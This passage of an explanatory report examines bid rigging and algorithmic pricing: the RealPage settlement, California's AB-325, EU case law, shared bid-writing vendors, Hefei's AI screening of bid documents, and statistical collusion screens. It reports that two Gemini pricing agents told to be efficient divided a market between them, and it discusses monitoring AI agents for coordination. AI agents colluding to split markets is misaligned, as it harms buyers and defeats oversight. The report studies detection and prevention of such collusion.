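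In a separate government case, the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says that its proposed settlement with RealPage bars the use of competitively sensitive information to set rents. Hogan Lovells' *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information* explains that the software may not use competitors' nonpublic data, current or historical, when it recommends a price. RealPage may train its models on such data once it is at least 12 months old. According to the Federal Register notice, the company must also ensure that certain features do not help competing landlords align their prices. The Justice Department says RealPage will also accept a court-appointed monitor.

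AAI (2026), an American think tank on competition law, asked the department how these terms would prevent RealPage from setting common pricing rules. A rule such as "never discount by more than 3%" can align prices without anybody's private data. Similar prices that come only from a shared base model would probably also still be possible under the ban on data, since the model needs nothing from the rival firm. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states suing RealPage asked the court to reject the company's argument that the federal settlement had made their claims pointless.

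### California and Europe

California's competition statute, the Cartwright Act, covers bid rigging and now also regulates shared pricing software. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to influence a price or commercial term. The law, in force since January 2026, forbids using or distributing such an algorithm only as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or while coercing someone else to adopt its recommendations.

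The first ban adds fairly little, because conspiracies were already illegal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) describes the bill as a clarification. An early version would have gone much further by prohibiting algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reports that lawmakers dropped that provision.

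A change in California procedure may matter more. A plaintiff alleging a conspiracy there now only has to state facts that make an agreement plausible, whereas federal courts generally require facts at the outset that exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. A buyer in California who suspects collusion among bidders that share a vendor therefore has a better chance of reaching the stage where it can demand their documents, though it still has to prove the agreement.

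Hovenkamp believes the coercion clause would have changed the result in *Gibson* if the customers had sued under California law. This is not obvious, because the hotels were free to reject the recommendations. Much may depend on whether courts see an automatic setting or persistent pressure from a supplier as coercion.

European law also requires an agreement or other coordination, but a firm can join one by doing very little. In *Eturas* (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies shared an online booking system whose administrator messaged them about a 3% cap on discounts and built the cap into the software. The European Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless, for example, they had publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it to the authorities. A bidder whose vendor announces a minimum margin for all its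 customers should therefore object in writing.

European authorities have also acted against public signals. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a case in which container shipping companies had announced non-binding future price increases. The European Commission made the companies stop these announcements but did not fine them. Neither case covers two firms that merely rent the same model and get similar advice from it.

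### Rivals with one bid-writing vendor

Suppose builders A and B both subscribe to a service that drafts proposals and suggests prices. If the service advises each firm using only that firm's own costs and past bids, their subscriptions probably don't amount to an agreement between them. Buying the same popular product is no more suspicious than using the same spreadsheet. Correlated bids would not change this, because a court needs evidence of an understanding and the shared base model alone could have produced the correlation.

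The position changes if the vendor learns from all its customers' bids and uses them to recommend a price. The service would then clearly use competitor data, so it would count as a common pricing algorithm in California. A and B would still not have broken the law unless there was also a conspiracy or coercion. But a sales brochure promising that "firms in your area no longer need to undercut each other" would be useful evidence of a conspiracy.

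The Californian law is less clear about published award prices. The National Law Review points out that the law does not define "competitor data" or distinguish public from nonpublic data. The law could therefore cover a tool that looks up last year's winning price, although an estimator who looked up the same price by hand would attract no attention.

The law could also apply to the written proposal. Its definition of a commercial term includes the level of service, so a vendor that advised every bidder to offer repairs within eight hours, when some could manage four, might be influencing one. The buyer would get worse service at the same price, and a test of prices would not detect this.

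The RealPage terms would be a reasonable starting point for the vendor's own rules, but the 12-month limit suits rents better than tenders. Rents change constantly, so a year-old figure has lost much of its value. But if a hospital holds a cleaning tender every four years, the previous bids are still the latest information about each rival when the next tender begins. A vendor could instead exclude a customer's private bids from training until the same buyer has held another tender for that work.

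The most sensitive time is when A and B are preparing bids for the same contract, because the vendor then holds both sealed offers on its computers before the deadline. The vendor should keep the files apart and ensure that neither the model nor the vendor's staff can use one firm's draft to advise the other. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes an analysis of the bill that describes the aim of competition law as preserving "independent centers of decisionmaking". A can argue much more easily that it remains such a centre if its own manager sets the final margin without seeing a recommended one.

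### Counting independent decision-makers

Innocent and collusive links between bidders leave the same traces in bids, so Xu and colleagues propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to tell the links apart. They measure this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the bidders' squared market shares, where a bidder's share is how often it led the bidding. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally large bidders that would produce the same concentration.

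| How they counted Ethereum bidders | Groups | Index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every name separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Names grouped by known operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Operators also grouped by similar bidding | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

A market that seemed to have 15 equal competitors had about four. Most of the drop came from learning who owned which names rather than from analysing how they bid. Grouping names by bidding behaviour alone was unreliable, and at one setting it split one operator's names and combined two separate operators. The figures cover a single day, and the available records identified the operators of only 24 of 48 builders.

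The same idea is useful in a tender, because bidders whose prices always move together give the buyer no more competition than a single bidder. In the road example, *n* independent firms produce an expected lowest price of

£1.0m + £0.3m ÷ (*n* + 1)

With five independent firms, the price the buyer expects to pay would fall to £1.05m. If three of the five always bid the same price, the buyer would in effect have three bidders and expect to pay £1.075m.

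But counting firms as one decision-maker works much better when they share an owner than when they share a model. If the three firms shared only a base model and charged the same price in 5.3% of tenders, the buyer would expect to pay about £1,300 more than with five independent firms. Counting the three as one would put the extra at £25,000, nearly twenty times too high. Because so many bidders use ChatGPT, it would also make almost every tender look short of competition.

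A buyer counting independent bidders should therefore first look for owners, shared staff and outside consultants who set prices for more than one bidder. The buyer should also include vendors that recommend the final price, but not those that only write the text. A low count can't show wrongdoing and is no reason to exclude anyone, but it means that five bids may come from fewer than five competitors. The buyer may then want to find another bidder before opening the bids.

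### Old remedies for new agents

In their January 2026 survey, Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people already use against collusion into five groups: sanctions, rewards for confessing or reporting, monitoring, market design and governance. They suggest an equivalent of each for AI agents. Most of these equivalents are untested, and several assume that somebody runs the whole system and can change the agents, but a public buyer can't retrain a bidder's agent or switch off its memory.

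Sanctions are easier to apply to firms than to agents. According to the survey, a developer could escape a penalty on "Model A" by releasing a slightly altered "Model A.1". Tendering mostly avoids this problem, because a firm signs the bid and a buyer can fine or exclude that firm whichever model it used. Penalising the agent itself can work in a simulation. In one described in the survey, simple pricing programs stopped colluding when the researchers imposed a large enough penalty on any price above the market average. In a tender, such a rule would punish a builder who bid higher after noticing that the ground was contaminated.

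Offering immunity to firms that confess has been very effective against human cartels. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2bn by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. But immunity doesn't help when the link between bidders is a shared model, because no firm has anything to confess. Requiring bidders to declare that they set their prices independently doesn't help either, since A and B could both sign honestly. A buyer could also ask who or what recommended the price, which would at least reveal a common pricing vendor.

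The survey also proposes monitoring agents' messages, prices and stored notes, but says monitors will struggle to tell coordination from correlation when agents share training data or a similar design. Xu and colleagues found the same problem on Ethereum.

Market design is more promising for shared models because it doesn't require anybody to prove intent. In the French mobile phone market, three established operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012, and then all three launched low-cost brands. A new bidder can help in the same way whether the others have an agreement or just use the same software. The survey also recommends a greater variety of models. This should weaken the kind of link that Xu and colleagues measured, but the effect is too small to justify buyers dictating which software bidders use.

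Vendors are better placed than buyers to find the link. Jain and Kiran propose that firms test pricing agents in simulations with differently worded instructions before using them. In their small experiment with Google's Gemini, two agents told to be efficient divided a market between them after two rounds, while agents told to dominate the market had only partly divided it after five. Wording is especially concerning when competitors share a vendor, because one hidden instruction may guide the prices of all the vendor's customers.

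A vendor could invent 20 firms with different costs, have its tool price 200 past tenders for each, and measure whether the unexplained parts of the prices are correlated. Because the test would compare 190 pairs of firms, it could detect an average correlation of 0.05, which would be too small for a buyer to detect in the bids of two real firms. If the correlation were closer to 0.5, the vendor could let its customers set the final price.

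## Hefei's search for bid rigging in 200,000 bid documents

A buyer can rarely inspect the models its bidders use, but it can compare all the bids it receives. Hefei, the capital of Anhui province in eastern China, uses a language model to do this. By June 2026, the model had scanned more than 200,000 bid documents and helped the police in 324 bid-rigging cases.

The city's tendering centre developed the model with the AI company iFLYTEK in 2024. According to Xinhua, they trained it on 290 legal documents and 82.9 terabytes of data, including past tenders and bids. Since the start of 2025 the model has also checked about 36,000 tender documents from buyers and flagged 3,264 questionable clauses, some of which quietly excluded certain firms.

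### What the software compares

In a tender for a sewer pipeline, the model found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors in the bids of two firms that had supposedly worked independently. The typing errors are the strongest sign of collusion, because two honest firms may both copy a paragraph from the tender document or a picture from a pump maker's catalogue, but they are unlikely to make the same 44 typing errors unless they copied those too.

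Older software looks for traces of the computers involved, such as two rival bids uploaded from one internet address. Experienced cheats easily avoid matching addresses by using a second laptop and another connection, but other traces are easier to overlook. In a case that Anhui's transport department published in August 2026, two bidders for a road upgrade had prepared their cost files using estimating software with the same licence key. The county fined each firm about 38,000 yuan.

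Wang Conghu, the procurement scholar, told 凤凰网 that software now also links bidders through shareholders and staff, and that investigators can add social insurance and tax records. He considers it suspicious if five firms that look independent in one tender always bid together and the same one always wins.

### 324 cases and an unknown number of false alarms

The Hefei figures leave out how many bids the model flagged and how many of those flags were wrong. The 324 cases it supported could have come from 400 flags, which would make it very accurate, or from 40,000, which would mean investigators spent most of their time on honest firms. "Supported" is also vague, since the police may already have had suspects in some cases and used the model only to compare their files. The total also doesn't show how many cases ended in a conviction.

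Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms because the software compares bids in pairs. The 288 bids in the Shangyu river tender make 41,328 pairs. If a text comparison wrongly flagged 1% of honest pairs, it would produce about 400 false alarms.

The number of rigged tenders the model missed is unknown too. In November 2026, after a tip-off, Hefei's tendering regulator cited the rule against linked bidders and annulled three awards to a large state-owned builder that had bid alongside another firm. Two of the tenders were years old, but the builder signed the third contract, worth about 114 million yuan, in January 2026, when the model was already in use.

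Hefei could estimate both kinds of error by having investigators examine a random sample of flagged tenders and another of unflagged ones.

### The Jiangshan lighting contract

The best-known success of this kind of software was in the Jiangshan lighting tender, which had 26 bidders, and it did not depend on similar bids. The winner had ordinary credentials but high technical marks, and this mismatch set off warnings of unfair experts and bid rigging, which led investigators to the 500,000-yuan bribe. 吕 reports that Feng Jiang, the official who acted as go-between, had thought the arrangement too private for anyone to discover. In November 2025, a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for taking bribes.

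The system compared the marks with the credentials that were supposed to justify them, which gave better evidence than high marks alone. If 26 honest proposals get normally distributed marks, the best one will typically be about two standard deviations above the average, so almost every winner looks unusual.

The flaw was in the human scoring. If the winner was the only firm that cheated, comparing the text of the 26 bids would have found nothing. The investigation then led to a 2020 purchase that comparing text would also have missed. For more than 200,000 yuan, Feng had written the specifications around one firm's products, much as the employee in Bellingham did with ChatGPT.

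Bribed scoring still happens in places with advanced software. In December 2026, Hefei's regulator fined an evaluator who had admitted giving biased high marks in a 2025 tender for an underpass and roads. The winning side had paid 100,000 yuan for the marks, but a middleman kept half. In Chuzhou, a city near Hefei, experts whose marks differ from the average by 30% or more have to explain them in writing, according to 滁州网. That threshold is too loose to stop this kind of biased marking. If four experts on a panel of five give a proposal 48 out of 60, the fifth can give it full marks and still be only 19% above the average. That would raise the proposal's average by 2.4 points, six times bidder B's winning margin in the first section.

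### Rechecking old tenders

Several Chinese authorities are now using software to recheck tenders that ended years ago. Shanghai's platform began a trial in May 2026 and has rechecked 12,000 past construction projects, using nearly 200 million records. Anhui is reviewing every construction project since 2021. Its officials are looking for suspicious patterns, including firms that almost never win, groups that regularly bid together, firms that win unusually often and experts who favour particular bidders, according to 安徽新闻网. China's customs service has built 65 screening models and gathered data on more than 40,000 projects, according to 中国新闻周刊. Guangzhou's system has over 80 risk indicators and has analysed more than 138,000 projects, 陈 reports.

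None of these accounts gives a false-alarm rate, and a long list of indicators makes one more necessary. Suppose each of 80 indicators wrongly flags 1% of honest projects, independently of the others. The chance that an honest project sets off at least one is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55

Real indicators overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, a project that triggers one of 80 indicators may be ordinary, and investigators need to know which one.

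### Prices that are too close, or not close enough

Economists were screening for bid rigging long before language models existed, mostly by analysing prices. The simplest screen measures the spread of bids in a tender. Honest firms have different costs, so their prices differ. Cartel members often start from the agreed winning price and add a little for the cover bids, which leaves the prices close together.

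央广网 reports that in a concrete tender in central China, an employee of the buyer told three suppliers which of three lots each would win. Each was to bid 41% below a published market price on its own lot and one or two percentage points higher on the others. If the three bids for a lot were 59%, 60% and 61% of the market price, their standard deviation would be 1.7% of their average. For honest bids of £1.00m, £1.10m and £1.20m, it would be 9.1%. But honest suppliers who all buy cement at the same price may also bid within a few percent of each other.

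Another screen measures the gap between the lowest bid and the next one. In honest tenders, the two are sometimes almost equal. A cartel has reason to avoid such near-ties, because a small mistake in a cover bid could give the contract to the wrong firm. Suppose the bids are £1.40m, £1.60m, £1.62m and £1.64m. The winner is £200,000 below its nearest rival, while each losing bid is only £20,000 from the next. One tender like this proves little, since the winner may have bid low because it had idle machines nearby. It is harder to find an innocent explanation when the same group of firms has bid in 300 tenders without a near-tie.

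Cartels can adapt to both screens. *561家公司围猎医院招标项目背后* (刘, 2026) describes a ring that entered 561 firms in one hospital tender, where the price closest to a partly random benchmark would win. The organisers estimated the benchmark's likely range and spread the firms' prices across it in steps, so one was almost certain to win. Those prices would have passed a test for low spread, but a test for unnaturally even steps might have caught them.

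### Taking turns

A screen for rotation checks the order in which firms win. If four equally strong firms compete honestly for 12 contracts, the chance that they win in a strictly repeating order is about 1 in 700,000. Few cartels rotate so strictly, so investigators may instead test whether a firm becomes less likely to win just after it has won. Honest firms can show this pattern too. For example, a builder who has just taken on a bridge may have no crew free for the next one and bid high.

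Rotation is hard to detect when contracts differ in size, because a cartel may give one firm a single large contract and another firm three small ones. Adding up the value of each firm's wins helps, but large firms also win more under honest competition.

### Recurrent losers in the Philippines

Many governments do not publish losing prices, which rules out the first two screens. In *Recurrent losers*, Villamil and Kertész (2026) designed a screen that needs only the names of the bidders and the winner. They applied it to 200,065 contracts that district offices of the Philippine public works department awarded between 2017 and 2025.

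The screen looks for firms that lose to a particular rival suspiciously often. For each pair of firms that met in at least three tenders at the same office during one congressional term, it calculates how likely the winner's record would be if every bidder in a tender had an equal chance. For example, if firms A and B both enter 12 tenders with four bidders each, B should win about three. The probability that B wins nine or more by luck is about 1 in 2,600.

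Even such a rare result will occur by chance if the screen tests enough pairs. Villamil and Kertész ran 245,368 tests, counting A's losses to B and B's losses to A separately. With a cut-off of 0.04%, roughly 100 would have looked suspicious by chance. They therefore used a standard correction that aims to keep such chance results to 5% of all flags at each office, and required at least three wins. The screen flagged 8,728 relationships, or 3.6% of those tested. In 84% of these, the loser had never won a tender that both firms entered. In the most extreme case, two firms entered the same tender 171 times, and one won 164 contracts while the other won none.

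The 5% target covers only flags caused by luck, not every flag on an innocent firm. The calculation assumes every bidder has the same chance of winning, but a firm that owns the only quarry in the district will repeatedly beat its rivals without cheating. Villamil and Kertész acknowledge this and present the screen as a way to choose where to investigate.

All ten offices named in official investigations or charges had flagged relationships in the latest period, but so did about three quarters of all offices, so this is weak evidence that the flags detect bid rigging. Two of the three offices referred for suspected bid rigging provide better evidence, because they were among the twelve with the largest share of tenders affected by flagged relationships. Their shares were 57% and 58%, against an average of 26% at other offices with flags. The third office's share was 27%.

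The screen can miss a well-balanced rotation. If four firms take turns, each wins a quarter of the tenders, as the equal-chance model predicts. The screen also misses firms that agree not to bid, because they record no losses. It would have trouble detecting a ring like the one at the hospital, which can borrow new names for every tender, so that few pairs appear together often enough to test.

Competition authorities outside China already run simpler screens. Villamil and Kertész cite an OECD review of screens in Brazil, South Korea and Denmark that compare how often firms win, or how they do against particular competitors. These screens can flag a firm with an unusual overall record but may miss one that wins a normal share of its tenders and always loses to the same rival.

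### When honest rivals share a drafting tool

Text comparison, unlike screens based on names and prices, depends on who wrote the proposals. Honest rivals that use similar drafting models may submit similar plans and phrases, which would raise the number of false alarms. Because most bidders are honest, even a small increase in the share of them wrongly flagged can make false alarms outnumber real cases.

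Suppose 200 of 10,000 pairs of bids (2%) are rigged, and a text screen catches 90% of the rigged pairs. These numbers and the false-alarm rates in the table are illustrative, since nobody appears to have published real ones.

| | Rigged pairs flagged | Honest pairs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 10% false alarms, because honest rivals share a drafting tool | 180 | 980 | 16% |
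| The same, but cartels reword their bids and the screen catches only 30% | 60 | 980 | 6% |

In the second row, the screen catches as many cartels as before, but five out of six flags are now on honest firms. A city that reported only its solved cases would report the same number in both rows.

A cartel can also have a model rewrite each member's proposal in a different style, correct the typing errors and replace the pictures. It could quickly reword the 456 matching passages in the sewer bids. 吕 expects cartels to change their methods as detection models learn to recognise them, so those models will need continual updates based on real cases.

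To reduce the false alarms, buyers could have several popular models answer the tender's questions many times before comparing bids. They could then ignore any passage that also appears in those answers or in the tender document. Any remaining match, such as the same invented site measurement in two bids, would be more suspicious. This would not help detect reworded bids, though, and a stricter similarity threshold would let even more of them through.

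### Payments, owners and shared files

The most useful evidence is therefore the kind that bidders would not produce just by using the same chatbot and could not remove by rewriting their proposals. Payments between rivals are the clearest example. In the hospital tender, firms that only lent their names received 4,000 yuan each. The organisers prepared the prices centrally the night before the deadline and sent them to the firms, then sold the contract on to another builder for more than 10 million yuan. Rewriting the 561 proposals would not have changed the payments, the price files or which builder was on the site.

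Rewriting a bid also leaves messages and testimony intact. In the concrete case, the buyer's employee had sent a supplier a written commitment over WeChat, and people involved described the agreement to reporters. Nor does a rewrite hide common owners, shared staff or repeated losses to the same rival. Linked prices, which tests of a single firm miss, are weaker evidence because the rivals may just share a pricing model.

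Bidders can hide all of this, but hiding a payment or an owner takes more effort than rewording a paragraph. The hospital ring used phones and accounts registered to other people, and two cartel members can buy separate software licences.

A second kind of evidence can make the flags from a weak text screen more reliable. If half of the rigged pairs among the 1,160 flags in the second row of the table had a common owner or a shared licence key, compared with 1% of the honest pairs, checking for these links would leave 90 rigged pairs and about 10 honest ones, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. The check would miss the other 90 rigged pairs, and investigators would need other evidence to find them. The second check also adds much less if the two clues aren't independent. For example, honest firms that hire the same consultant may share both the text and the licence key.

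Informants are still important. The hospital investigation began with a letter to the police, and Hunan province now pays up to 100,000 yuan for a tip that investigators can confirm.

### A lead for investigators

People who work with these systems fairly consistently treat a flag as a lead rather than proof. Wang says that a clue is not evidence, and that a system warning of bid rigging has to show its grounds, such as strange prices or a shared owner, so that officials can check them. Guo Tao, an AI specialist whom 吕 interviewed, also calls the output a risk lead and warns that investigators who treat it as fact may prejudge the case. National policy also says the tools should "dig for clues to suspected bid-rigging" and give others a reference, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*.

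This may be hard to keep to when officials are under pressure to find cases. Li and Caldwell report in *Enhanced enforcement against bid rigging in China* that Chinese criminal cases involving bid rigging rose by about 50% in 2025, while the total number of criminal cases fell. Even a flag that uncovers no wrongdoing can take up an honest firm's time and drive away customers. Wang has noticed that some buyers now hesitate to hold normal meetings with bidders.

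Honest firms can protect themselves by keeping records. Li and Caldwell describe industry guidelines, in effect since January 2026, under which contractors should document how they decided to bid, set the price and prepared the documents, and should check for suspicious similarities before submitting. For a firm that uses a drafting model, useful records would include its prompts, its own source material and the cost estimates behind its price. If its proposal resembles a rival's, these records could show that the firm produced the wording independently.

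The guidelines are less useful for old bids. Some Chinese regions are reviewing tenders from as far back as 2012, and a small builder is unlikely to have kept its drafts for 14 years.
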